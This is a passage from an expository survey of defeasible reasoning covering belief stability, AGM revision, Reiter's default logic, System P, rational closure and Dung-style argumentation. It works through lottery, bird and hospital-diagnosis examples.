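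In 2013 Leitgeb proposed that people should believe the strongest stable claim, here that the patient has bacterial meningitis, and everything that follows from it. In *The Stability of Belief* (2017) he allowed any stable claim to take its place, so a cautious doctor may believe only that the patient has some form of meningitis. The Lockean thesis then holds with a threshold of 90%. All three assumptions hold, but nobody can fix the threshold in advance, because it depends on the probabilities.

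Stability blocks the lottery paradox by ruling out the belief that any given ticket will lose. If we learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability that ticket 1 loses would fall to 50%. But if we distinguish only between ticket 1 winning and losing, "ticket 1 loses" is stable and we may believe it.

The same thing happens to the diagnosis. Suppose the doctor distinguishes two kinds of bacteria, which account for 35 and 25 of the 60 points. If the doctor learned that the cause was either the second kind or something other than bacteria, "bacterial meningitis" would fall to 25 points out of 65, or 38%. The claim is no longer stable, although the doctor has no new evidence about the patient. Each finer division tends to remove more beliefs. Hans Rott argues in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* (2017) that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical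 for real life.

A simple case from *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) supports this. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that this takes at most seven tosses is over 99%, but it falls to 50% if the first six land tails. So the belief that seven tosses will be enough is unstable, as it would be for any larger number, even though it seems perfectly reasonable.

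*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Leitgeb's stability condition also allows a person's beliefs to change without new evidence. A doctor could believe today that a patient has bacterial meningitis and tomorrow, with no new evidence, believe only that the patient has some form of meningitis. Both beliefs meet the condition. Ensuring that the doctor keeps the first one requires a further rule about how beliefs should change.

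### Revising beliefs

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. Two of its principles are:

- Preservation: if the new information is compatible with your beliefs, keep them all.
- Inclusion: adopt no belief that doesn't follow from your old beliefs together with the new information.

Lin and Kelly asked whether these principles fit Bayes's rule. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and receive the same evidence. One accepts some claims before the evidence arrives and then revises them directly. The other updates the probabilities first and then decides what to accept. If the two always end up with the same beliefs, the method of acceptance and revision *tracks* Bayes's rule. Someone using such a method no longer needs the probabilities once they have formed their beliefs.

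Lin and Kelly proved that if a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible acceptance rule can track Bayes's rule and satisfy both principles. A sensible rule, in their sense, never accepts a contradiction. It accepts a single answer for some range of probabilities and only a disjunction of answers for another. It also keeps an accepted answer as that answer's probability rises towards 1 while the odds among its rivals stay the same.

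They reject Preservation, using an example about two friends called Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Nogot owns one, a 25% chance that Havit does, and a 15% chance that neither does. We might then believe that one of them owns a Ford. Now we learn that Nogot doesn't. This is compatible with our belief, so under Preservation we should keep it and conclude that Havit owns a Ford. But most of the belief's probability came from the chance that Nogot owned one, and the probability that Havit does is now only 25/40, or 62.5%. Dropping the belief seems more sensible.

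Lin and Kelly's own rule compares odds. With a limit of 3, it rejects an answer if the most probable answer is more than three times as probable. In the Ford example, it rejects "neither" at the start, since 60 is four times 15, but no longer rejects it once Nogot is ruled out, since 25 is less than twice 15. The rule tracks Bayes's rule because ruling out some answers does not change the odds between the others. The beliefs it yields are consistent and closed under conjunction. Isaac Levi had described the rule earlier but rejected it because it lacked a justification in decision theory.

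Its weakness is that it can lead us to believe something improbable. Goodman and Salow give the example of a deck of cards that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to be a trick deck containing only aces of spades. If we ask which deck it is and which card we will draw, the trick deck has a probability of 10% and each of the 52 cards from an ordinary deck has 1.7%. With a limit of 5, the rule rejects all 52, so we should believe that the deck is a trick. If we ask only whether the deck is ordinary, then by the same rule we should believe that it is.

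Goodman and Salow propose listing the answers from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold, then believing that the truth is on the list. Answers tied for last place are all included. In the earlier version, *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), they present this as a theory of normality, in which probability determines which outcomes are more normal than others. Every belief is then probable, and beliefs are closed under conjunction. Preservation fails, and they think it should fail. If the first toss lands tails, someone who believed that the coin would land heads within seven tosses should now believe only that it will do so within eight.

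In their theory, what a person may believe still depends on the question they are asking. Before 100 tosses of a fair coin, someone who asks how many will land heads may believe that no more than 90 will. Someone who asks for the exact sequence may believe nothing of interest, because all the sequences are equally probable. This dependence may be unavoidable, since Lin and Kelly prove theorems in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (2012) that count against making acceptance independent of the question.

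Other philosophers would rather keep Preservation. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) shows a drawback of doing so with Leitgeb's 2013 rule and Bayesian updating. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn of four red balls, three green and three blue. If we learn that it is green, we believe that it is not blue. If we learn that it is not green, red has a stable probability of 4/7, so we again believe that it is not blue. Yet before we learn either, the rule doesn't let us believe this, because learning that the ball was green or blue would reduce the probability that it is not blue to 50%.

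The rule therefore fails at reasoning by cases. A doctor who used it might wait for a test before accepting a conclusion that would follow from either result. Leitgeb can satisfy all of AGM by letting the threshold shift when evidence arrives, but Mierzewski finds the reason for this shift unclear unless we already want to satisfy AGM. Given Lin and Kelly's theorem, he suggests that we may have to give up reasoning by cases to keep Preservation. Preservation seems easier to give up, since the Ford example gives a reason to break it and we have no comparable reason to reject reasoning by cases.

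### Keeping only probabilities

On Jeffrey's view that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, these paradoxes disappear. Each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing and the probability that they all lose is zero, and these probabilities are consistent. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* objects that science depends on accepting some statements outright, for example that a measurement is not wrong by more than a stated margin. Jeffrey's rule could handle an uncertain measurement, but somebody would have to supply a probability for every instrument reading.

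A compromise is to accept a claim only for a particular purpose, when the remaining doubt is too small to affect the decision. If one of a thousand lottery tickets wins £500, each ticket is worth 50p on average. A ticket's owner can take it as settled that the ticket will lose when planning next year's spending, but not when somebody offers to buy it for 20p. This explains why combining accepted claims goes wrong, since the negligible doubts about each ticket add up over a thousand tickets. Acceptance still depends on the probabilities, and the owner, who must sometimes judge without calculating that the doubt won't matter, can be mistaken.

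### Combining defeasible conclusions

Many defeasible logics let us infer the conjunction of any two conclusions we have drawn, and we can apply this rule any number of times. Suppose a hospital's computer uses the default that a discharged patient will not come back the next day, which is right 99.9% of the time. It draws this conclusion about each of 1,000 patients, combines the conclusions, and infers that nobody will come back. If the cases are independent, the probability that at least one patient will come back is 63%.

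A logic could keep the rule and withhold the separate conclusions whenever there are too many of them, as stability theory does in the lottery. The computer would then draw no conclusion about even one patient. A less drastic remedy, suggested by Adams's sum rule, is to store an upper limit on the doubt attached to each conclusion and add the limits when combining conclusions. This is too cautious when errors overlap, but it requires only one extra number per conclusion. With a threshold of 99%, the computer could combine its conclusions about ten patients but not eleven.

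## Rules with exceptions: default logic and its successors

Nobody could list every exception to the rule that discharged patients do not come back the next day. AI researchers met this difficulty in the 1970s when they tried to give computers everyday knowledge. A program that contains the rule "all birds fly" wrongly concludes that penguins fly. If the rule includes exceptions for penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings, the program cannot conclude that a new bird flies until it has ruled out every one of them. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to logics for reasoning with such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) treats that issue as the point at which the field matured.

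If a logic lets conclusions depend on the absence of information, new information can force us to withdraw them. For example, a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database concludes that there is none. If someone later adds one, the agent has to withdraw that conclusion, even though every earlier entry is still there.

### Reiter's defaults

Ray Reiter's default logic (1980) adds rules with three parts to ordinary logic:

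prerequisite : consistency check / conclusion

"Birds fly" becomes

bird : flies / flies.

If we accept that Tweety is a bird, and "Tweety flies" is consistent with everything we accept, we may conclude that Tweety flies. Reiter called the statement we check for consistency the "justification", although it needs no evidence in its favour. A default is *normal* if its justification and its conclusion are the same, as they are here.

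"Everything we accept" includes whatever the defaults themselves add, so the definition is circular. Reiter dealt with this by defining an extension, which is a set of statements that a reasoner could reasonably end up accepting. To test whether a set E is an extension:

1. Start with the facts.
2. Add everything that follows deductively.
3. Add the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite we have reached and whose check is consistent with E.
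4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.
5. E is an extension if the result is exactly E.

Step 3 uses the finished set E, so in general we have to guess E before we can test it.

Suppose our only fact is that Tweety is a bird, and we guess that E consists of this fact, "Tweety flies" and whatever follows from them. Nothing in E contradicts "Tweety flies", so the default adds it, and we get back exactly E. If we instead guess that E contains only the fact and its consequences, the default still adds "Tweety flies", so the result no longer matches the guess. So there is just one extension, and in it Tweety flies.

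If we add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the default can no longer apply, because "Tweety flies" contradicts them. Tweety does not fly in the only extension, so we have lost a conclusion while keeping all our premises.

The result is less satisfactory if "penguins don't fly" is also a default. Whichever default we apply first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. Most people would let the more specific rule win, but Reiter's logic doesn't include this principle. John Horty's version lets the author of the rules rank them. The author could also write the exception into the check, as in "bird : flies and is not a penguin / flies", but would then have to foresee the exceptions, which defaults were supposed to make unnecessary.

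### Conflicting defaults

Sometimes neither rule is more specific. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

Quaker : pacifist / pacifist
Republican : not pacifist / not pacifist

Logicians call this the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram. If E contains "Nixon is a pacifist", the Quaker default adds that statement and the Republican default cannot apply, so E is an extension. By the same reasoning, another extension contains "Nixon is not a pacifist". A set that leaves the question open is not an extension, because both defaults would then apply.

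On the cautious (or sceptical) reading, a conclusion follows only if it is in every extension, so nothing follows about Nixon's pacifism. On the bold (or credulous) reading, a conclusion follows if it is in at least one extension, so both "pacifist" and "not pacifist" follow. Nobody should believe both, but the bold reading can be useful for listing defensible positions to choose from.

The cautious reading can still be risky. Suppose a doctor's defaults support bacterial meningitis in one extension and cerebral malaria in the other, and patients with either illness normally need a hospital bed. "This patient needs a bed" follows cautiously because it is in both extensions, although the reasons for it are incompatible. Horty argues that such "floating conclusions" are acceptable when a mistake would matter little compared with the value of having a conclusion, and that people should avoid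 them as the consequences of error become more serious. The doctor can accept this one, since an unnecessary bed is a minor mistake.

Some sets of defaults have no extension at all. The simplest example is a single default with no prerequisite:

: the café is empty / the café is not empty

If E contains "the café is not empty", the check fails, so nothing could have added that statement to E. If E does not contain it, the check succeeds and the default adds it. Therefore, no set passes the test.

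Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but two sensible-looking rules can have the same effect. Suppose somebody has posted a parcel, and we have these defaults:

posted : arrived and undamaged / arrived
arrived : damaged / damaged

If E contains "arrived", the second default adds "damaged", and the first default then fails its check, so it could not have added "arrived". If E does not contain "arrived", the first default applies and adds it. No E therefore satisfies Reiter's definition, and a reasoner who follows it has nothing to accept, not even that somebody posted the parcel.

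An extension always exists if all the defaults are normal. For other defaults, Witold Łukaszewicz changed the definition in 1988 so that the check for each applied default must still hold after later defaults are applied. The first parcel default then blocks the second, and we conclude only that the parcel has arrived.

Even normal defaults can behave oddly. Suppose we have no facts and two defaults:

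: the café is open / the café is open
the café or the bakery is open : the café is closed / the café is closed

The café is open in the only extension, so "the café or the bakery is open" also follows. But if we add this second conclusion as a fact, the second default can apply before the first, giving another extension in which the café is closed. On the cautious reading, we can then no longer conclude that the café is open, even though we added only something we had already inferred.

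Default logic also cannot reason by cases. If Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and both the Amish and Quakers are normally pacifists, Smith is presumably a pacifist. But we accept neither "Smith is Amish" nor "Smith is a Quaker", so neither default applies.

### System P

In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor approached the matter from the other end. They asked which general rules any reasonable relation of defeasible consequence should obey. Write A |~ B for "if A, then normally B", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or". The rules now known as System P are:

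- **Reflexivity.** A |~ A. If A, then normally A.
- **Left logical equivalence.** If A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. Rewording a premise makes no difference.
- **Right weakening.** If A |~ B and B logically implies C, then A |~ C. Whatever follows deductively from a normal conclusion is also a normal conclusion.
- **Cut.** If A |~ B and A ∧ B |~ C, then A |~ C. We may use a conclusion as a premise for further conclusions.
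- **Cautious monotony.** If A |~ B and A |~ C, then A ∧ B |~ C. Learning something that we already expected does not remove other conclusions.
- **Or.** If A |~ C and B |~ C, then A ∨ B |~ C. We may reason by cases.

The café example breaks cautious monotony and the example of Smith breaks Or, so default logic does not satisfy System P.

These rules imply a seventh, And, by which A |~ B and A |~ C together give A |~ B ∧ C. Cautious monotony first gives A ∧ B |~ C. Reflexivity and right weakening give A ∧ B ∧ C |~ B ∧ C, and Cut then removes C and then B from the premises. Anyone who accepts System P and the default "this ticket will normally lose" for each ticket in a lottery must therefore accept that normally all the tickets lose.

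Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor also explained what |~ means by treating some possible situations as more normal than others. A |~ B holds when B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true. In the most normal situations with a bird, the bird flies and is not a penguin. To find out about penguins, we have to look at less normal situations, where the bird may not fly. Cautious monotony holds because, if B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true, those are also the most normal situations where A and B are both true.

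The ordering can leave two situations incomparable, but no situation can be more normal than itself. If one situation is more normal than a second, and the second is more normal than a third, then the first must be more normal than the third. There must also be no endless series of ever more normal A-situations without a most normal one.

Their representation theorem shows that every ordering of this kind gives a relation that obeys System P, and that every relation that obeys System P comes from some such ordering. Someone who doubts the orderings can therefore examine the six rules of System P instead, and vice versa.

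Lehmann and Magidor later noticed that the same rules govern a logic of conditionals that Ernest Adams had published in 1975. In Adams's logic, "if A, then B" means that the probability of B given A is as close to 1 as we like. Hardly any everyday default is that reliable, and "birds can fly" is not, so this interpretation leaves open how much confidence the rules preserve at ordinary probabilities.

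### When "normally" means "more often than not"

*Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (Billington, 2026) proposes 17 principles for reasoning without numbers about what is usually true. Billington considers 14 of them necessary, and two of those 14 contradict System P.

One of the two rejects And, because each ticket in a lottery is likely to lose but they cannot all lose.

The other rejects Or. In a lottery with seven tickets, the probability that ticket 5, 6 or 7 won is 3/7, so this is less likely than not. The probability rises to 3/5 if we learn that neither 1 nor 2 won, or if we learn instead that neither 3 nor 4 won. By Or, it should also be likely that 5, 6 or 7 won if we learn only that at least one of these two reports is true. But only one ticket wins, so at least one of the reports must be true, and the probability is still 3/7.

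Billington is right if a rule means "more often than not", and Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor are right if it means that the conclusion holds in all the most normal situations. A doctor's rules of thumb fall somewhere between the two, so the doctor has to ask how often each rule fails before relying on either account.

Billington's principles forbid two conclusions that cannot both be true, but allow three that cannot all be true. For example, in a lottery with three tickets, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins" are each likely. He also defines Plausible Logic, which satisfies all the necessary principles and allows general statements with "all" and "some". Its rules can have priorities, and a conclusion needs a supporting rule and an answer to every rule against it.

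Plausible Logic has eight proof algorithms. One deals only with facts, four draw plausible conclusions at different levels of strictness, and three help to assess opposing evidence. The four levels differ in how they treat disputed evidence. Suppose one rule supports a conclusion, and the only rule against it depends on a claim whose evidence is evenly balanced. The least strict algorithm accepts the conclusion, and Billington compares this standard to the "balance of probabilities" in a civil court. The two strictest do not accept it, which he compares to requiring proof "beyond reasonable doubt". The same choice arises in argument-based systems, and it depends on how bad a mistake would be, as with a treatment threshold.

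### Rational closure

System P has a different weakness, which is that too little follows from it. Given that birds normally fly, we cannot derive that green birds normally fly, because in some orderings the most normal green birds are flightless. Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak (2026), in *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic*, found the same weakness in a logic for representing several points of view. Even if physicists typically accept Newton's laws and the typical astronomer's standpoint is a version of the physicist's, we cannot infer in their logic that astronomers typically accept Newton's laws.

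A further rule, rational monotony, is meant to let us ignore irrelevant details:

If A |~ C, and A |~ not-B does not hold, then A ∧ B |~ C.

Birds normally fly, and it is not the case that birds are normally not green, so by rational monotony green birds normally fly. If situations are pictured as ordered by normality, the rule corresponds to sorting them into levels, with everything on one level more normal than everything on the next. The rule is controversial. The example of the two friends who might own a Ford counts against both it and Preservation, its counterpart in the theory of belief revision.

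Adding rational monotony to System P is not enough to conclude that green birds normally fly. We can apply it only if we know that birds are not normally some other colour, and the rule "birds normally fly" does not settle that. In 1992 Lehmann and Magidor solved this problem by treating every situation as normal as the rules allow. The result is called the rational closure of the rules, and Judea Pearl independently proposed an equivalent system.

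Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026), in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*, set out the calculation in two stages, which we can follow with four rules:

1. Birds normally fly.
2. Birds normally have wings.
3. Penguins are normally birds.
4. Penguins normally do not fly.

The first stage ranks the rules by checking which kinds of thing could exist if no rule had exceptions. A bird could exist, provided that it has wings, flies and is not a penguin, so rules 1 and 2, which are about birds, get rank 0. A penguin could not exist, because it would have to both fly and not fly. The next step repeats the check with only rules 3 and 4. A penguin could then exist, so these two rules get rank 1.

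The second stage answers a question by starting with all the rules. If they contradict what we know about the case, it drops those of rank 0, then those of rank 1, and so on until the contradiction disappears. The answer is whatever follows deductively from the remaining rules.

| What we know | Rules left | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bird | 1, 2, 3, 4 | It flies and has wings |
| It is a green bird | 1, 2, 3, 4 | It flies and has wings |
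| It is a penguin | 3, 4 | It is a bird and does not fly |
| It is a bird that does not fly | 3, 4 | Nothing about wings |

It now follows that the green bird flies, and the more specific rule about penguins overrides the general one without anyone assigning priorities. But we can no longer conclude that a penguin has wings.

### The drowning problem

Penguins are an exception to rule 1, and the calculation drops rule 2 for them as well. Logicians call this the drowning problem, because a single exception submerges every other default about the same thing. In the picture, a winged penguin breaks only rule 1 and a wingless one breaks both rules, but they are on the same level because rational closure ranks a situation only by the highest-ranked rule it breaks.

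Lehmann's lexicographic closure (1995) remedies this by counting the broken rules, starting with those of the highest rank. A winged penguin breaks fewer rules than a wingless one, so it is more normal, and we can conclude that penguins have wings.

Counting broken rules makes the conclusions depend on how the rules are written. Suppose that Swedes are normally tall, that Swedes are normally fair, and that Jon is a short Swede. If Jon is fair he breaks one rule, and if he is not he breaks two, so we conclude that he is fair. Now replace the two rules with one: Swedes are normally tall and fair. A short Swede breaks this rule whether or not he is fair, so we can no longer conclude that Jon is fair. Yet the single rule is equivalent to the pair in System P, since And derives the single rule from the pair and right weakening derives the pair from the single rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of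 Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning finds that every attempt to solve the drowning problem has a drawback of this kind.

Counting can also favor the wrong rule. Suppose we expect Anne, Phil and Frank at a party, and then learn that either Frank will miss it or both Anne and Phil will. Under lexicographic closure, we conclude that Anne and Phil will come and Frank will not, because this breaks one expectation instead of two. That is a poor guess if Frank never misses a party and the other two usually travel together.

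According to the same encyclopedia entry, a growing number of researchers think we should not try to solve the drowning problem. If birds normally have strong forelimb muscles, we should not infer that a flightless bird has them, because the muscles are there for flying. But it would be odd not to infer that a flightless bird lays eggs. Robert Koons suggests that causal relations determine which defaults survive an exception. Causal information also helps with the Yale shooting problem, a puzzle about predicting the results of actions.

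Suppose patients with bacterial meningitis normally have a fever and normally have a stiff neck, and this patient has no fever. If the fever is missing because the patient took paracetamol, the doctor should still expect a stiff neck. If it is missing because the patient's immune system is too weak to produce much inflammation, the doctor should not expect one. The two rules and the missing fever are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only these can be right in both. A skilled author might convey the difference by writing separate rules for independent symptoms and a single rule for symptoms that disappear together. The dependence on wording would then be useful, but only if every author followed the convention and knew enough medicine to apply it.

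### Is it logic?

The philosopher David Israel objected in 1980 that non-monotonic logic confuses logic with the theory of inference, a branch of epistemology. Logic, he argued, concerns what follows from what, and adding premises can never undo that. People do withdraw conclusions, but he held that this belongs to the theory of inference. His distinction resembles Harman's distinction between implication and inference.

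The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning replies that defeasible consequence has uses besides determining what people should believe. We use it to plan for situations that may never arise, and to work out what a story leaves unstated, where we may suspend some of our usual defaults. It also shares many formal properties with deductive consequence, including Cut and reasoning by cases in the systems that obey System P.

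Israel's objection also affects the systems in this section unequally. System P is monotonic in one sense, because adding statements of the form "if A, then normally B" never removes a statement of that form that it could already derive. Someone who accepts Israel's definition can therefore still regard System P as a logic of statements about what is normal. The objection applies better to rational closure, which assumes that any exception the rules do not imply is absent. Adding a rule such as "green birds normally do not fly" can overturn that assumption. Whether the assumption is justified matters more than whether we call this step logic. The justification depends on how complete the set of rules is.

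### What it costs to compute

Israel also pointed out that no mechanical procedure can list the consequences of a typical non-monotonic theory. For deductive arguments with "all" and "some", no procedure can decide every case, but a computer that searches for long enough will find a proof if there is one. Default logic lacks this guarantee because, to apply a default, the computer has to establish that the default's check is consistent with everything else, which means showing that no proof of the opposite exists. Defenders answer that some accepted systems of deductive logic have no such procedure either. That may justify calling default logic a logic, but it doesn't solve the practical problem for a hospital that needs an answer.

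If the facts and rules involve only a fixed list of yes-or-no statements, a computer can always find the answer eventually, but the number of extensions may be enormous. Thirty unrelated conflicts like the one about Nixon produce 2³⁰ extensions, more than a billion.

Rational closure avoids this growth because it gives a single ranking. With 100 rules, the first stage takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 checks for contradictions, and answering each question after that takes at most about a hundred more. Each check is an ordinary deductive problem, so the total computing time depends mainly on how complicated the rules are.

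Dennison and colleagues tested their program on sets of 25 to 325 rules. With 325 rules, it answered a question in about 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for an existing program. The test was easy because each question asked about a rule already in the set. The rules could link only single statements, such as "bird" and "flies", so the program could not represent "patients with a fever and a stiff neck normally need antibiotics".

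Casini and Straccia (2026), in *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure*, applied rational closure to DL-Lite, a family of simple languages for describing the contents of large databases. Their method rewrites a question so that an ordinary database system can answer it with the defaults taken into account. As the amount of data grows, answering questions stays in the same very low complexity class as it would without defaults. One of their two languages allows rules with several conditions, so it could express the rule about antibiotics. Neither language allows a rule whose conclusion contains "or", so a hospital could not use them to record that patients with these symptoms normally have either bacterial or viral meningitis.

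## Arguments and defeaters

A doctor who queries a database of defaults gets an answer, but a colleague who disagrees will want to know the reasons for it and what could overturn them. In another family of defeasible logics, which grew out of Pollock's work in philosophy and Ronald Loui's in computer science, one lists the arguments for and against a conclusion and works out which survive.

### Two kinds of defeater

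Pollock called a consideration a prima facie reason for a conclusion if it supports the conclusion unless something defeats it. That a wall looks red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a decorator's statement that she painted the wall white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the link between the reason and the conclusion. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives the example of red lighting, which can make things look red when they are not. Once we know about the lighting, the wall's appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red. But the lighting is no evidence that the wall is another colour, since red walls look red in red light too.

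Suppose the laboratory reports that granulocytes make up less than half of the white cells in the patient's spinal fluid. This is a prima facie reason to believe that the patient does not have bacterial meningitis, and it lowers the doctor's estimate of the probability of the disease from 31% to about 3%. If a culture then grows the bacteria, the doctor has a rebutting defeater and should be nearly certain of the disease. If a technician instead reports that the cell counter was misclassifying granulocytes that morning, the doctor has an undercutting defeater. The estimate returns to 31%, because the machine's fault is not evidence for or against the disease.

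Pollock held that every defeater is of one of these kinds, including the more specific rules that override general ones. If most birds fly but most penguins do not, learning that Tweety is a penguin undercuts the inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies". Similarly, a known frequency for a narrower group of patients undercuts an inference from a wider group with a different frequency. This is close to Reichenbach's advice about reference classes.

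### Dung's framework

Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. The technician may have been talking about a different cell counter, in which case the doctor can rely on the count after all. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung found a general way to work out where such a series of objections ends. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignores what the arguments say and considers only which of them attack which. His main definitions are:

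- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that we cannot enlarge without making it inadmissible.
- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set whose members between them attack every argument outside it.
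- The **grounded extension** is what we get by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument whose attackers the accepted arguments all attack, and so on until there is nothing to add. (This procedure may need extending if an argument has infinitely many attackers.)

The example of the cell counter is a chain of three arguments:

- **A**: The patient does not have bacterial meningitis, because the laboratory reports few granulocytes.
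- **B**: The report is no guide, because a technician says that the cell counter was faulty.
- **C**: The technician's remark is irrelevant, because it concerned another machine.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it. C attacks A's only attacker, so we also accept A. The grounded extension is {A, C}, which is also the only preferred and the only stable extension. Even a cautious reasoner may therefore conclude that the patient does not have bacterial meningitis. If somebody then finds a log showing that the technician meant this machine after all, the log supports a new argument that attacks C. We then accept the new argument and B, and give up A.

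Now suppose that two documents disagree about the patient's reaction to penicillin:

- **G**: The reaction was life-threatening, because the family doctor's letter describes it that way.
- **H**: The reaction was a mild rash, because the hospital record describes it that way.

If the documents are equally reliable, G and H attack each other. No argument is unattacked, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {G} and {H}, and both are stable. On the cautious reading, as with Nixon, nothing follows about how severe the reaction was. The doctor still has to choose a drug. If an equally effective antibiotic from another family is available, the doctor should give that one, since acting on H could kill the patient if G is true.

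Three arguments that attack one another in a circle give a different result. In one of Pollock's examples, Jones says that Smith is unreliable, Smith says that Robinson is unreliable, and Robinson says that Jones is unreliable.

| Arguments | Admissible sets | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | ∅, {C}, {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
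| G and H attack each other | ∅, {G}, {H} | ∅ | {G}, {H} | {G}, {H} |
| Three attack in a circle | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set. Dung proved that there is always at least one preferred extension, but the last row shows that there may be no stable one. Adding an unrelated argument about ceftriaxone would not create one, so the conflict among the three witnesses would leave a reasoner who relied on stable extensions with no extension from which to draw a conclusion about ceftriaxone. Reiter's default logic has the same fault, as the two defaults about the parcel showed, because its extensions correspond to stable ones, as Dung also proved.

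A cautious reasoner who uses the grounded extension can also disagree with one who uses preferred extensions. Suppose the patient's family remembers no reaction to penicillin, and this is the only objection to giving the patient an allergy wristband. Both documents contradict the family's memory and outweigh it. Whichever document we accept, the objection fails, so the argument for the wristband is in both preferred extensions. It is not in the grounded extension, which is empty because every argument has an attacker. Here the preferred extensions give the more sensible result. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, declines to call either approach right in general and says that the better sense of "justified" may depend on the application.

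An undecided argument can also prevent us from accepting others. Prakken's example is Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. Living there is a reason to think he owns a gun. Being a Quaker is a reason to think he is a pacifist, and so presumably doesn't own one, but being a Republican is a reason to think he isn't a pacifist. On either the grounded or the cautious preferred reading, we may not conclude that he has a gun, although the only objection rests on the disputed claim that he is a pacifist. Logicians call such an objection a zombie argument. The least strict of Billington's algorithms would disregard it.

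### Building arguments with ASPIC+

Dung's framework does not specify where the arguments and attacks come from. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project, fills this gap. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, build arguments from premises with two kinds of rule. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules only create a presumption in favour of theirs. The doctor's argument against ceftriaxone then has three steps:

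1. The hospital record reports a life-threatening reaction to penicillin. (premise)
2. So the patient had such a reaction. (defeasible rule: hospital records are normally right)
3. So the patient should not receive ceftriaxone. (strict rule: nobody who has had such a reaction should receive a beta-lactam)

An opponent can attack this argument in three ways. A nurse might reread the record and find that it lists only a rash, which undermines the premise. The family doctor might say that the reaction was mild, which rebuts step 2. Or a clerk might report that the hospital has been mixing up patients' records, which undercuts the rule behind step 2. The rule in step 3 is strict, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to attack an earlier step.

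In ASPIC+, undermining and rebutting succeed only if the part under attack is not stronger than the attacking argument, while undercutting always succeeds. Modgil and Prakken call the successful attacks defeats, and these serve as the attacks in Dung's framework.

Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed in 2007 that the arguments in any extension should meet certain conditions:

- **Sub-argument closure.** If an argument is in the extension, so is every smaller argument that forms part of it.
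- **Strict closure.** Whatever follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules is also an accepted conclusion.
- **Direct consistency.** No accepted conclusion is the negation of another.
- **Indirect consistency.** No contradiction appears even after we add everything that follows by strict rules.

These conditions are easy to break. Suppose John wears a wedding ring, so he is presumably married, but he also often goes to parties, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under a strict rule, married people are not bachelors, and the argument from his parties is the stronger one. The argument from the ring leads to "not a bachelor", but it is too weak to defeat "bachelor". The argument from his parties cannot attack "not a bachelor", because that conclusion comes from a strict rule. We therefore accept that John is married, a bachelor and not a bachelor. Adding the reversed rule, that bachelors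 are not married, solves the problem because the stronger argument can then attack "John is married".

Using all of classical logic as the strict rules creates another difficulty, because anything follows from a contradiction. The family doctor's letter and the hospital record contradict each other, so we could combine them into an argument against any defeasible conclusion, such as that the patient has a fever. Prakken describes a variant of ASPIC+ that prevents this by applying strict rules only to consistent statements and never applying one strict rule directly to the result of another.

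Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, report that ASPIC+ defines conflict only between pairs of statements, which is too narrow for some database languages. In these languages, three or more statements can conflict jointly although no two of them do. Their system lets several arguments together attack another argument.

### The strength of a chain

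Pollock's weakest-link principle holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or defeasible step. He defended it by arguing against treating strength as probability. If a conclusion needs 100 independent premises and each is 99% probable, the probability that all of them are true is only 37%. Yet an engineer readily calculates the size of a girder from 100 measurements.

This defence is weak because the engineer does not need every measurement to be exactly right. A sensible design has a safety margin, which is a way of drawing a weaker conclusion, as Adams and Levine did with their survey. The principle also gives a bad result for the 1,000 discharged patients. It makes the conclusion that none of them will come back tomorrow as strong as the conclusion about each one, although at least one probably will. The probability of the weakest premise is the highest probability that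 all the premises could have together. They reach it only if the weakest premise is false whenever any other premise is false.

For some arguments the last defeasible step seems to matter more than the weakest. Prakken compares two cases of the same form:

- Someone is snoring in a university library, which presumably counts as misbehaving, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave. But the person is a professor, and the library may not deny access to professors.
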